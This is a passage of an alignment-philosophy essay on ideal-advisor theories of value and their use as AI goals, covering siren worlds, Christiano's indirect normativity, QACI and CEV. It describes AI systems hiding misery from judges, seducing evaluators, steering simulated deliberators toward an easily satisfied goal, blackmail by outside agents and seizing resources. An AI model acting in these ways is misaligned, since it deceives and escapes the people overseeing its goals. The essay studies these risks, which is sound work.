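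If the ideal judge's approval defines what is good, a siren world that the judge approves of is good by definition. Critics cannot say that the judge has overlooked its true value, because on this view it has no value apart from the verdict. They can object that the result is absurd, but defenders have already accepted results of that kind. Carlsmith allows that some possible agents would still want to maximize suffering, or to eat bricks, after any amount of coherent reflection, and that the view must count at least some of them as making no mistake by their own values. Critics can still attack the procedure that produced the judge, by arguing that it corrupted the original person and so the verdict has no authority.

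David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asks what reason someone who holds this view has to idealize the judge. It makes sense to check a watch's battery before relying on it, because a watch that isn't working properly can show the wrong time. But if the watch's reading determined what time it was, any reading would be right, and there would be no reason to check. Likewise, if approval makes things good, it is unclear why the approval of a calm and informed judge should count while that of a drunk and ignorant one does not.

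One answer comes from Norlin's comparison of these accounts to the standard view of color, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Color then depends on how people respond, yet we still discount how things look under a red lamp. An account of the good can likewise depend on people's responses and count only those given under certain conditions. However, the conditions for color are ordinary daylight and ordinary eyes, and people broadly agree about them, whereas nobody has ever been in the conditions that Firth and Railton describe.

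David Sobel replied to Enoch that people who ground a person's good in desire have their own reason to look to informed desires. Enoch was not persuaded and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. One such reason for looking to informed desires is that people can be wrong about what they are getting. In Carlsmith's example, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy. But Doggo is really a simple, unconscious robot made by mischievous aliens, and if Alfred knew this, he would no longer care in the same way. Taking Doggo to the park never gave Alfred the happy puppy he wanted, so his informed desire seems better than his actual one without appeal to any independent standard of value.

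Carlsmith thinks this justification covers too little. Another of his characters, Denny, is inclined to buy a grand piano, although he knows that giving the $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives in expectation. If he imagined more vividly what saving those lives means, he would want to donate. Unlike Alfred, Denny isn't mistaken about any fact. Imagining the lives more vividly strengthens one of his motives against another, and if this counts as an improvement, something other than his ignorance has to explain why.

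#### Choosing the procedure

Carlsmith assumes that people's beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, unlike those of a machine with "maximize paperclips" written into a separate part of its program. Such a machine could be given more knowledge without changing its goal. For people, idealization is supposed to make the whole tangle coherent, and the view defines a person's values as whatever comes out, so nobody can check the procedure by asking whether it preserved them. Some procedures, such as hitting people on the head, are clearly wrong, but it is hard to say on what basis the view excludes them.

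The facts alone do not determine the right procedure. People with full information would know the consequences of their choices, but they would still need a way to weigh an intuition about a particular case against a simple principle that conflicts with it. The order in which people read books and have experiences may also affect the values they end up with, even if they eventually read and experience everything.

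A natural alternative is to treat the procedure the person now endorses as the right one. But people are often as torn about how to make up their minds as about anything else. This option also leaves no way to criticize their preferences about procedures. Some people would choose a procedure that locked in their present beliefs before they learned anything uncomfortable, and others would willingly look at a pattern of pixels that reprogrammed them.

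Some people would presumably choose a different idealization procedure if they were wiser, but appealing to their idealized attitudes is circular, because identifying those attitudes already requires a procedure. Carlsmith considers requiring only that someone who went through a procedure would endorse it afterwards, and concludes that this is "too cheap." Whoever could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make that person regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Similarly, the viewer in Armstrong's siren world feels wiser with every year of looking and would endorse the experience.

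Smith's requirement of convergence looks more promising, since it would be reassuring if people who started with different values and reflected in different ways all approved of the same world. Carlsmith hopes for some convergence and thinks it plausible that few of his idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium. But he also describes the possibility that one of the ideas a fully informed mind must encounter would take over everyone who encountered it. The idealized judges would then all agree because they had fallen for the same idea. If their agreement defines the good, there is no standard by which to call this a failure.

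### If approval only indicates the good

Suppose instead that an ideal judge's approval is evidence of goodness, as a watch's reading is evidence of the time. Enoch's question then has an easy answer, because informed and calm judges are more likely to be right than ignorant and drunk ones. But if goodness is independent of the judge's approval, the judge can also be wrong about it, so a siren world may be one that the judge mistakenly scores high despite its low true value.

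Defining a fully informed judge as one who also knows the truths about value would rule out such errors. The judge's verdict would then be infallible, but it would not help a designer, who would learn only that the good is what someone who knows what is good would approve of. If the judge's information leaves out truths about value, the designer needs an independent reason to trust how the judge gets from the other facts to a verdict.

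We have reason to trust a watch if it agrees with other clocks. The nearest equivalent for an ideal advisor is to compare its verdicts with our own in cases where we are confident, such as whether torturing children is wrong. But a good record on ordinary cases is as weak a guarantee for the advisor as it was for a human inspector.

A judge's methods may also have a good record in other subjects. Carlsmith discusses a suggestion, which he credits to Nick Beckstead, that people reflect on values in whichever way has worked in subjects with right answers, such as physics and mathematics. He objects that someone who thinks approval creates value has no obvious reason to do this, because on that view there is no independent truth about value to get right. The suggestion makes more sense if there is such a truth. Even then, success in other subjects is only indirect evidence, since a preference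 for simple theories could help people predict the motion of planets but mislead them about what makes a life worth living.

### Concealment

An AI cannot deceive a judge who knows everything. Firth's observer would know about any suffering in a siren world, and so would Railton's advisor, insofar as the suffering was part of the person's circumstances. Armstrong's puppeteer would also fail, because the judge would know which inhabitants are puppets. Full information therefore rules out deception, one of the two ways a bad world can win approval, whether the judge's approval defines what is good or only indicates it.

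Brandt's version does not go that far, because his patients use only the science of their own day and publicly accessible evidence. If a machine hid misery in a way that present science couldn't detect, the patients could vividly picture every available fact and still approve.

Knowing a fact also doesn't protect a judge who can't understand what it means. Shemmer's fullest statement of a full-information account therefore requires the judge to be able to understand all the information about every life open to the person, and to have experienced all those lives. A judge would need a mind unlike any human one to understand suffering hidden as deeply as it is in Armstrong's siren world.

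Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, "galaxy Joe," whose brain is as big as a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world full of complicated patterns of light that bounce between tiny mirrored machines. The machines compute something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz, but when Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, the closest short answer is "no." Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe gravely tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

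The person who has to decide is in much the same position as someone encountering a siren world. The advisor may have discovered something precious that the person cannot yet grasp, or it may have become alien to the person. The person has only the advisor's word to go on, and by hypothesis would agree with the advisor after going through the same changes. Full information ensures that the advisor isn't missing anything, but it also makes the verdict impossible for the person to check.

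### Seduction

A full-information condition specifies which facts the judge has but not how the judge learns them. Velleman argued against Brandt that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they are presented. A charity's annual accounts and a film about one child it saved may convey the same information about what a donation does, but they don't have the same effect. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy requires the facts to be represented vividly, but there are many ways to do that.

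Giving the judge every presentation of every fact may not fix this, because the presentations would still come in some order, and earlier ones might change how the judge reacts to later ones. Each would also have some length and intensity. A judge who took everything in at once, like Firth's observer, would avoid the problem of order, but some facts could still be more vivid than others. One possible standard is to make every fact as vivid as if the judge perceived it, but perception isn't impartial either, since people feel more about what is close to them or has a face.

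Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), describes an honest civil servant who would become corrupt if he thought vividly about what bribes could bring him. The thoughts are accurate, he need not be wrong about anything else, and Brandt's procedure requires dwelling on thoughts of this kind. Few people would conclude that taking the bribes is therefore good for him, let alone right.

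The civil servant's case has the same form as the case of Denny and the piano. Both men know the relevant facts, and vivid imagination changes what they want. Most people regard Denny's change as an improvement and the civil servant's as corruption. A defender of Brandt could reply that full exposure would include vivid thoughts about the people whom corruption harms, and that these might outweigh the thoughts about money. But if they didn't, Brandt's definition would support taking the bribes. Anyone who is sure that this result would be wrong is relying on a standard that the procedure does not supply.

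Brandt responded to a related worry, that repeated exposure could wear a desire away as deconditioning does. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation would actually diminish it, not merely because we can imagine that it would. The book objects that a claim about what "would actually" happen to a desire is still about an imaginary situation. Even if Brandt's distinction holds, it restricts the procedure to changes that would actually happen, and the civil servant's corruption could be one of them.

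Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would convert her too. She now regards such a conversion as brainwashing, but after reading the book she would think she had found a more compelling vision of life. A fully informed judge must know what is in the book, so it seems that her ideal advisor must have read it.

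One test for brainwashing is whether the method would have worked with any content. An orator who could convince people of anything gives them no reason to believe what he says. Carlsmith, who credits discussions with Carl Shulman, thinks this test catches some cases but not enough. It wrongly counts love of one's hometown as brainwashing, since most people would have become attached to a different town had they grown up there. It also misses the egoist novel, which works only because of what it says.

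Defining seduction as a change by a route that the judge would have disowned beforehand handles the novel better, because the altruist disowns it in advance. But this definition relies on people's actual attitudes toward procedures, which have the difficulties Carlsmith describes. Someone who is happy to look at the pattern of pixels has disowned nothing, so he cannot count as seduced by the pixels, whatever they do to his values. And someone who disowns all persuasion in advance could never count as having learned anything from an argument.

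#### A judge who doesn't care

A fully informed judge could also approve of a terrible world without being deceived or seduced, because the judge doesn't mind it. Shemmer points out that full information and skill in choosing means to ends do not guarantee good will toward the person advised. If an informed self wants leisure for itself and hard work for its actual counterpart, the sensible conclusion is that it perversely wants its counterpart to suffer, not that hard work is good for that person. Railton's account seems to rely on people being well disposed toward versions of themselves.

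Shemmer argues that requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the account circular, because being benevolent toward someone means aiming at their well-being, which the account was supposed to explain. Campbell does make his observer benevolent, defining benevolence as impartial care for the welfare of conscious creatures. He avoids the circularity because he is explaining moral value, not well-being, but he still needs a separate account of welfare.

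Campbell's addition of benevolence would matter for siren worlds, because a benevolent observer has a reason to reject their hidden misery. Firth's observer knows about all of that misery but is not defined as compassionate. Firth hoped that knowledge and disinterestedness would have the same effect. However, requiring benevolence moves some of the content of "good" from the observer's verdict into the definition of the observer, which designers would have to write down.

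### Whether the advisor still speaks for the person

The idea of an informed advisor draws on an ordinary wish, which Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes as the ideal of a bird's-eye view of all the lives open to a person, including what each would be like to live. She and Sobel both argue that no single advisor could have such a view.

Norlin's review illustrates the difficulty with the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. One must already be somewhat sensitive to appreciate the first and somewhat insensitive to appreciate the second. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy by comparison, because the person eating them stays the same. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to adapt so completely to each that no personality would be left to prefer either.

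If the advisor instead lived the lives one after another, memories of earlier lives would affect how the advisor experienced later ones. A sensitive person pretending to be obtuse, for example, does not learn what it is like to be obtuse. If the advisor forgot each life before starting the next, no one could compare them at the end. The advisor could rely on reports of the lives, but first-hand experience was meant to improve on such reports.

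Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such an advisor to be impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. He also points out that her arguments apply to accounts on which the judge knows everything. He thinks Rosati might accept the account if full information meant only what the person is capable of knowing. Shemmer thinks the argument from incoherence succeeds against Railton's view as usually stated. He says one reading of Railton escapes it, though he doesn't argue for this in his paper.

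Limiting the information in Norlin's way would keep the advisor recognizably human, but it would make concealment possible again, because a capable deceiver would hide things among the facts that a person is incapable of knowing. Many advisors are possible between the ordinary person and galaxy Joe, but the more deception an advisor can see through, the less it resembles the person it speaks for.

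Rosati has a further objection that doesn't depend on incoherence. What is good for people should connect with what they care about, and they may not care what their advisor wants. If someone hates chocolate, an imaginary self's obsession with it gives them no reason to order chocolate pie. A person without empathy may be unmoved by an advisor who has acquired it to understand other people's lives. Norlin leaves it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted.

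Rosati does not insist that the advisor be the same person in the ordinary sense. As Shemmer reports, she allows that the informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made someone seek a bird's-eye view, but she warns that so many changes to a personality might introduce traits we would find repugnant. Beaulieu (1997) defends the full-information account against Rosati's charge that it identifies people with their current motivations and so cannot properly address questions about what kind of person to be. He argues that a person's ideals are part of their motivations. On his view, the idealization would start partly from an altruist's ideal of herself, though the egoist novel might change that ideal too.

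Shemmer proposes a constraint that would better protect the actual person. He imagines that the person's informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. The informed self would like the actual person to convert too, but converting merely because the informed self wants it would be unreasonable. Shemmer therefore requires that someone the person reasonably trusts could see the justification for accepting the advice.

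Galaxy Joe's world of light might fail this test, and so might a siren world whose appeal nobody could explain to anyone who hadn't already succumbed. But the test could also exclude real discoveries about value that no trusted person can follow. It would not exclude the egoist novel if a person's trusted friends had read it. Shemmer bases what he considers the only coherent and determinate reading of Railton's account on this test, but he concludes that this reading falls short of what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

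### An advisor that a machine must estimate

A theory of what "good" means can be true even if nobody can work out what it implies for most questions, so none of these philosophers needed anyone to find out exactly what an ideal advisor would say. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommends theories based on ideal preferences as a promising approach for machines much more capable than people. But a machine can use such a theory only if it can estimate what the advisor would say.

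Let J now be the ideal advisor's verdict, with V still the true value, and write Ĵ(x) for the machine's estimate of J(x). The machine's total error then has two parts:

Ĵ(x) − V(x) = [Ĵ(x) − J(x)] + [J(x) − V(x)].

If the advisor's approval defines what is good, the advisor cannot be wrong about any outcome. But if the machine predicts that approval imperfectly, a search for outcomes with high predicted approval will tend to favor those whose approval the machine overestimates. The first premise of the siren argument therefore returns in a new form.

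This leaves designers better off in one respect than Armstrong's inspectors, who saw only what the AI showed them. A machine that estimates an all-knowing advisor's verdict can use everything it knows, including whatever it would otherwise have hidden. If it knows that a world contains torture and that the advisor would object, it should give that world a lower score. Its remaining mistakes would mostly be about how the advisor would react, and these are hard to check. A developer who suspects that a chatbot's reward model is wrong about what people prefer can show the chatbot's answer to some people, but nobody can ask fully informed selves about the light machines, because those selves don't exist.

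A machine built to satisfy people's actual desires could also succeed by changing those desires. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that rewiring people to be content lying quietly on the ground might be easier than building and maintaining a utopia for them as they are. A target based on ideal preferences can be exploited in the same way if the advisor is an idealized version of whoever exists after the machine has acted. Designers could prevent this by basing the advisor on the person as they were before the machine acted. Railton's wording already suggests this, since it refers to the person's present situation.

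Designers would have to be equally specific about the rest. Muehlhauser and Helm compare a machine to an enormously powerful genie that carries out its instructions literally, and they quote a warning that "there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine." A philosopher can speak of full and vivid information without saying how vivid it is or in what order the advisor learns things. Designers have to settle these questions or leave them to the machine, which may find some orders far more favorable to its plans than others.

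## A simulated person's long deliberation as the goal

A machine would have trouble estimating an ideal advisor's verdict, partly because no philosopher has specified exactly how an ordinary person would become one. Christiano's 2012 proposal does specify a process. The designers give a simulated person a computer with unlimited processing power and as much time as the person wants, but they don't inform or improve the person.

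### How the definition works

The proposal combines two mathematical objects, H and T. H is a model of a volunteer's brain. The designers collect detailed images of the brain and define H as the model that a brute-force search would find to explain them. T is an ideal computer, for example one that runs Python with unlimited memory. Nobody could build T or carry out the search for H, but designers can still define both precisely.

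The simulated person types programs into T and sees their output. Christiano expected the person to begin by creating a pleasant place to work and some colleagues, who might be copies of the person, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Together they would work out what should happen in the real world. The process then outputs a number, U, and the AI's goal is to maximize U.

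U is well defined even if nobody can calculate it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares it to the number of primes below some gigantic limit, which is easy to define but very hard to compute. Nobody can increase that number, and U is also the output of a fixed program, so it is puzzling how an AI could try to increase U. But U can still depend on the AI's behavior, because the people inside can use T to simulate the AI and its world, and can base U on what they find the AI doing. Similarly, a student has a reason to behave well if a distant teacher works out how the student will behave and sets a grade accordingly, even if the two never meet. Alternatively, the people inside could write a formula that scores every possible world, and the AI would try to bring about a world that scores highly.

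If the person accidentally started a program that never finished, the process would never produce a U. The designers could have T stop any program after a million years, but Christiano ultimately wanted the person to be able to run computations of any length, which rules out a permanent limit.

He proposed something so elaborate because time was short. He thought that people facing a possible catastrophe should focus on avoiding death and leave as much philosophy as they could to someone with more time. He said that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but he claimed the definition had the advantage of being precise enough for critics to say concretely what was wrong with it.

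### Acting before the answer is known

The AI begins without knowing U and may never work it out exactly. In the essay that Arbital reproduces, Christiano argues that an AI will behave sensibly as long as it is uncertain what the reflection would conclude. For example, suppose the AI assigns a 60% chance to the deliberators favoring one kind of future and a 40% chance to their favoring another, and U is 1 if it builds the one they favor and 0 otherwise. Building the likelier future at once gives an expected U of 0.6. If the AI can keep both possibilities open until it knows the answer, and doing so lowers U by 0.05, its expected U is 0.95, so it waits.

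One critic objected that exactly predicting a very long deliberation may be infeasible, and that defining a good approximate prediction may require solving the original problem another way. Christiano answered that the AI would not need a separate standard for approximate predictions, because it would choose the action with the highest expected U given its uncertainty.

This answer works only if the AI's uncertainty is reasonable. If the AI in the example were 98% confident, it would build its favored future immediately, because 0.98 is more than 0.95. If that confidence were misplaced, acting under uncertainty would not have protected anyone.

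Christiano also expected the AI to recognize some obvious facts about U. People can guess that the deliberators would oppose torture, so an AI that can follow any reasoning people can follow would avoid torture too. A commenter questioned this with a variation in which the designers supply only a cryptographic hash of the brain images, a short code from which nobody can practically recover them, and define H as the result of searching for images that match it. People could still guess that torture is bad according to U, but the AI could not deduce this from the definition. The commenter doubted that an AI with modest computing power would do much better with the original images.

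Christiano replied that the AI could learn from people, either by asking them or by copying how they predict one another. The commenter wondered what the AI could ask, since nobody can formally define "torture" for it.

Until the AI understands U, its goal gives it no reason to protect the people around it. It may know only that more computing power would help it find out what U is, and one commenter feared that it might consume the universe to get that power. Another thought this unlikely, because an AI able to work out that it should take over the world for the deliberators could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything.

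The AI is also uncertain only about what number the process will output. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a related problem for assistance games, in which an AI treats a human's utility function as unknown and learns about it through interaction. It points out that not knowing which utility function a person has differs from not knowing whether the person has one. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, no true utility function exists. In Christiano's proposal, U exists as long as the process finishes, but if Berlin is right, the deliberators would have to invent a ranking that their values do not contain.

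### Where siren worlds enter

In Armstrong's thought experiment, an AI chooses which worlds the judge will see. Christiano's AI cannot show the simulated person anything unless the person decides to simulate it, so the main danger is the person's own search. The person could have T generate every possible world up to some size, score each one with a test, and display the winner. T can search through whole universes, which critics of the siren argument doubted anyone could do. The proposal therefore combines an unlimited search with a judge who, at least at first, has an ordinary human brain.

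Searches for other things would be just as dangerous. If the person asked T for the most convincing moral argument that fits in a hundred pages, T would return whichever text has the strongest effect on that brain, whether or not the argument is sound. The person might also search all possible minds for the wisest advisor and get the one that seems wisest. Any resulting mistake would pass into U, and the AI in the real world would pursue it without having deceived anyone.

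The person does not have to search this way. They could use T only for mathematics and think about ethics slowly with a few colleagues.

The simulated person might also object on moral grounds to inspecting worlds in full. One commenter pointed out that a decent person would not want to create or observe worlds full of suffering, and might regard the inhabitants of a detailed simulation as real victims. But a person who refused to simulate worlds completely would have to rely on descriptions and summaries, where a world's flaws would be easier to conceal.

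### What long deliberation does to the person

A simulated person could also reach a bad conclusion without encountering a siren world. One commenter imagined being kidnapped and locked in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite, and a simulation of their brain would feel the same way. Designers could remove the parts of the brain responsible for boredom and resentment, but that would make it a different judge. Entertainment might distract the prisoner or change their values. If the simulation ended as soon as the prisoner answered, they would think mainly about their approaching death.

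Christiano replied that the comparison was not quite right, because a person with unlimited computing power would not be stuck in a bare box. His critics thought that so much power created new dangers. The person might create an attractive companion to relieve the loneliness, then stimulate their own pleasure indefinitely instead of working. Small early choices about the environment might also greatly affect later ones. Another commenter thought the task was far too hard for one person, who would have to create colleagues, organize them into a productive society, and keep everyone's values from drifting, including their own.

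Christiano also mentioned that the person's values might change if they realized they were in a hypothetical situation, as someone who found an infinitely powerful computer would. He expected this discovery to change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter. Another commenter argued that if people's real values are largely selfish, the simulated people would eventually notice and direct the AI to benefit themselves instead of the biological humans. They might do this while reasoning perfectly well. Railton's account avoids this problem by asking what an advisor would want the actual person to want. Designers could choose a volunteer who intended to follow that rule, but they could not make the simulated person keep to it.

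#### Decisions hidden in the model

The designers have to choose a person and decide how much of them to model. A commenter remarked that a village fool would fail at the task, and asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that modeling decisions contain hidden ethical decisions. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which seems a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but the capacity to suffer from it may be part of what makes people sympathize with others. Perhaps the simulated person should experience hunger but make no decisions while hungry. Every such choice could affect the result, especially over centuries of simulated time. The designers must also decide how much simulated time to allow, and people have much weaker intuitions about that than about right and wrong.

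#### Running the process until it converges

Christiano said that deliberation should continue until its conclusions have probably stopped changing. He also defended this approach against a proposal to infer people's values directly from their behavior. A real committee, for instance, may not yet have found the best compromise among its members, so an AI cannot infer that compromise from its past decisions. If the committee keeps deliberating, it can work out the compromise itself, and the AI only needs to predict where the discussion will end, without a theory of how committees or human minds are built.

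However, a process can converge on the wrong answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's view on some moral question is a number x between −1 and 1, and that each century of reflection replaces x with x(3 − x²)/2. A person who starts at 0.1 reaches 0.998 after eight centuries and then barely moves. Someone who starts at −0.1 reaches −0.998. Both have converged, and more time would not bring them together, so a slight difference in the person's starting view would have decided the outcome.

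Christiano has himself described people as having conflicting preferences about their own preferences, which may develop differently depending on the path their reflection takes. If so, convergence shows only that this particular run has finished. Convergence also doesn't protect against seduction, because the viewer in Armstrong's siren world becomes steadily more certain.

People could even converge too soon, by refusing to reconsider their views. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* says that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they are involved in, and that some of these games may make people want to freeze their views against further reflection.

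*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the hopeful possibility that the correct values stand out so clearly that even people who had settled on worse ones would eventually notice and adopt them. Many different starting points would then lead to the same values, but the post says this is not likely enough to bet the future on.

### Pressure from outside the simulation

Christiano's scheme resembles a trade between an AI and hypothetical people. The AI can act in the real world, but its only goal is for those people to output a high number. They care about the real world but cannot act in it, so they are meant to give the AI a high number in return for making the world good.

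An AI in that position would prefer a definition of U that is easy to satisfy. A commenter worried that if the people inside took account of what the AI would do, the AI could choose its behavior to lead them to such a definition. It would not need to send them a message, because they would learn of its behavior by simulating it. The commenter at first thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

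Another commenter answered that the AI has no such influence over people who do not listen to it. The process should take no input and should output its result blindly, and the people inside should avoid running the AI or any other dangerous program. On this view, it is fine for the AI to affect how well the world scores under a finished definition, but it must not influence the people who write the definition. The commenter who had raised the worry accepted the point about avoiding dangerous programs.

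This isolation would prevent the people inside from watching the AI's reasoning and rewarding or penalizing it accordingly, as Christiano wanted. Watching would give them detailed control over the AI, but it would also give the AI a way to influence them. They might reasonably begin in isolation and look at the AI only once they understood the risks, though they could misjudge when they were ready.

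#### Blackmail

Other agents might also try to influence the deliberators. In 2013 a LessWrong contributor announced a new argument against Christiano's approach and reported that Christiano, after discussing it, agreed it was serious. The argument combined the approach with "basilisks," which are arguments that merely thinking about a powerful agent gives that agent a way to threaten you. The contributor did not explain it further because the forum banned discussion of basilisks.

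The argument is probably that the simulated people, who have unlimited computing power, are likely to investigate what other powerful agents exist or could exist. Suppose one of those agents has committed itself to doing something terrible unless the simulated people choose a U that serves its purposes. They discover the threat by working out how that agent would behave, and they may give in. The agent would then control the AI's goal without ever having contacted anyone.

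In a reply, someone who was evidently Yudkowsky agreed that blackmail could let a distant attacker take over an AI but denied that indirect normativity was especially vulnerable to it. Any AI whose decision theory takes account of how other agents predict its choices faces the same danger, and even a more conventional AI is vulnerable to an opponent who can credibly commit to carrying out a threat. Nobody yet knew how to describe an arrangement under which blackmail reliably fails to benefit the blackmailer, and he thought the proper response was to work on that problem.

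Another participant argued that the people inside the simulation can notice whatever problems we can. They could refuse to bargain with anyone until they understood bargaining, so only problems with no solution should count against the proposal. This is a good reply if the deliberators see the danger before they start investigating other agents, but it helps much less if they learn about blackmail by discovering a threat.

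### Whether such a process can define human values

Armstrong returned to Christiano's proposal in 2018 and objected to its logic. He pointed out that we can already describe, from outside, how the process might fail. The people inside might be taken in by a siren world, give in to social pressure, or be twisted by their ideal environment in some way nobody has predicted. We can suggest precautions and admit that they might not work. But if the process's output defined our values, no output could be a failure. Since we recognize possible failures, we must be judging the output by some other standard.

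A defender could say that our values are whatever the process outputs when it goes well. The definition would then need a test of whether the process went well. Armstrong thinks a better understanding of what values are might make it possible to automate such a test and include it in the definition, which is one reason he wants an explicit theory of human values.

One participant replied that idealized people can also examine the process from outside. They could develop a theory of how deliberation goes wrong, quarantine parts of their own society, and watch them for signs of trouble. If noticing a failure is enough to fix it, any failure we can anticipate will not occur.

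Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, because it answers every difficulty by leaving it to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the failures himself and did not trust idealized versions of other people to notice them. They might also notice them too late, after altering their own minds. Since he did not consider himself special, he expected other people to find problems he had missed. Including all these people in the simulation would help, but a larger group would be more exposed to social pressure. He concluded that many people should look for flaws before anyone used such a scheme.

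Critics asked Armstrong why we should be better placed to solve these problems than our successors. He answered that we understand the pressures on us better than the pressures on simulated people, and that we agree more closely with our present selves than with selves who may have changed. He would therefore settle questions about values early and leave technical problems for later. As a compromise, another participant proposed that we work out a core set of dangers in advance, make sure the simulated people know about them, and let them discover the rest. Armstrong agreed, but thought a theory of values would be a direct way to work out some of that core.

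Armstrong is right that the output does not define "good". If his opponents are right, certain failures are unlikely, but even an unlikely failure is a failure by some standard other than the output. This does not refute Christiano's proposal, because an engineer only needs the output to be good enough to act on, and Christiano claimed only that the scheme was not obviously terrible.

In practice, the reply works best against dangers the deliberators can learn about beforehand. A volunteer who had read Armstrong's post before the brain scan would know about siren worlds from the start and could decide not to search for perfect worlds. The reply is much weaker against changes that damage people's ability to notice that anything is wrong. A group that quarantines some members to watch for corruption still depends on the watchers' judgment, and the quarantined members might persuade them.

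### Later versions of the idea

Christiano later replaced his definition while working on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. His main concern was that an AI capable of gaining power might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, as the commenter with the hashed brain images had warned. To a lesser extent, he also worried that hypothetical people in circumstances unlike ours might reach bad conclusions.

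In the newer version, the judges are people in possible real futures, whom the AI protects while they think. People today hand the decision to people in one of those futures, who may pass it on to later people. The last people in the chain say what they want to happen next, rather than rating their world. If the AI has not put itself in a position to achieve what they want, that counts against the earlier choices that led there. The AI would gain little by making their world look attractive, so this version weakens one of the incentives behind marketing worlds.

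Christiano described a problem he did not know how to solve. The people in a possible future may realize that something in their past was bad. But they have a reason to claim they are satisfied, because if they complain, the AI may choose a different future and they will never exist. They might favor their own future over better ones, just as the simulated people of 2012 might have favored themselves over the biological humans.

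Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) stays closer to the original proposal. Leake offered it as an alternative to a scheme in which an AI works out mathematically who its user is and what the user's utility function is. She thought it was hard to predict whether that scheme's mathematics would pick out the right part of the user's mind. QACI instead uses a real event in which a person receives a question as data, works on it for a while, and records an answer as data. The AI's goal depends on how the person would have answered a different question.

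*A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* formalizes this with a function that splits a world into the question and everything else. The function can then put a different question in the same place, and a matching function finds the answer. Applied to arbitrary possible worlds, these functions nearly always return meaningless results, and the hope is that the correct cases will still outweigh the noise.

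That hope requires the garbage to have no consistent bias. Suppose that correct cases make up 1% of the total weight and all favor plan A over plan B. If the other 99%, which is garbage, splits evenly, plan A wins. But if 2% of the garbage consistently favors plan B and the rest splits evenly, plan B wins, because that 2% is 1.98% of the total weight and outweighs the correct cases.

In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson give a full mathematical version of QACI that they believe has most of the critical details filled in. They work at Orthogonal, a research organization that plans to build a formal goal that would lead to good worlds and to design an AI that pursues whatever formal goal it receives. QACI is Orthogonal's best candidate for that goal.

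A single interval can be short, so the person need not spend centuries alone. But Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists QACI as a way to implement a long reflection or CEV. A series of short intervals could form a long deliberation if each answer became part of the next question. Each participant would start fresh, which should limit boredom and exhaustion. However, the written answers could still pass a mistaken or seductive idea down the series, and every participant would be the same person with the same weaknesses.

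Orthogonal presents QACI as an easier target than a goal such as "maximize diamonds" described in the language of physics, because the AI has to locate only pieces of data causally connected to a human. It accepts that this gives power to the human in the interval, and says the AI would maximize diamonds if the people there really pursued diamonds. By the same reasoning, if the person in the interval were deceived into choosing a siren world, the AI would build it.

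## Coherent extrapolated volition

QACI depends entirely on the one person who answers the question. Yudkowsky didn't want anyone, least of all the programmers, to have that much influence, so CEV includes everyone alive. The AI studies people as they are now and predicts what they would come to want, without needing a simulated person to deliberate and report a verdict.

Yudkowsky calls the procedure that makes this prediction a "dynamic," and he meant CEV to be only the initial one. Its main purpose is to work out what humanity would want to run in its place, which could be a better way of extrapolating, a constitution or something else. He presented the text as a sketch that was already out of date when it appeared, and said he might abandon the idea the next year.

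### How the AI extrapolates people's wishes

Four clauses in the definition of coherent extrapolated volition describe how the AI changes its model of a person. The clause "knew more" covers cases like Fred's. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but he would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there.

"Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, someone might plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought they would see and prefer a way that takes only three ropes and a teddy bear.

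The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would rather not have. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that the real cause is hatred. But Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it leaves the murder out of his volition.

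"Had grown up farther together" means that the AI has to predict how people would influence one another, including the social forces that make them kinder. It should not model the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone.

The remaining clauses specify how the AI uses the results. Where people's future views depend on decisions they have not yet made, the AI leaves the options open. It first determines which desires people would want it to count, then works out what people want from those desires alone. People's extrapolated wishes can also change or replace the whole procedure.

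Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is high when the AI can't predict what someone would want. It may know only that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is high when someone's wishes contradict each other. You wouldn't want the banana if you got it, but you would complain if you didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self, and how shaky the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, you would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious. At a long distance, you could not understand it at all.

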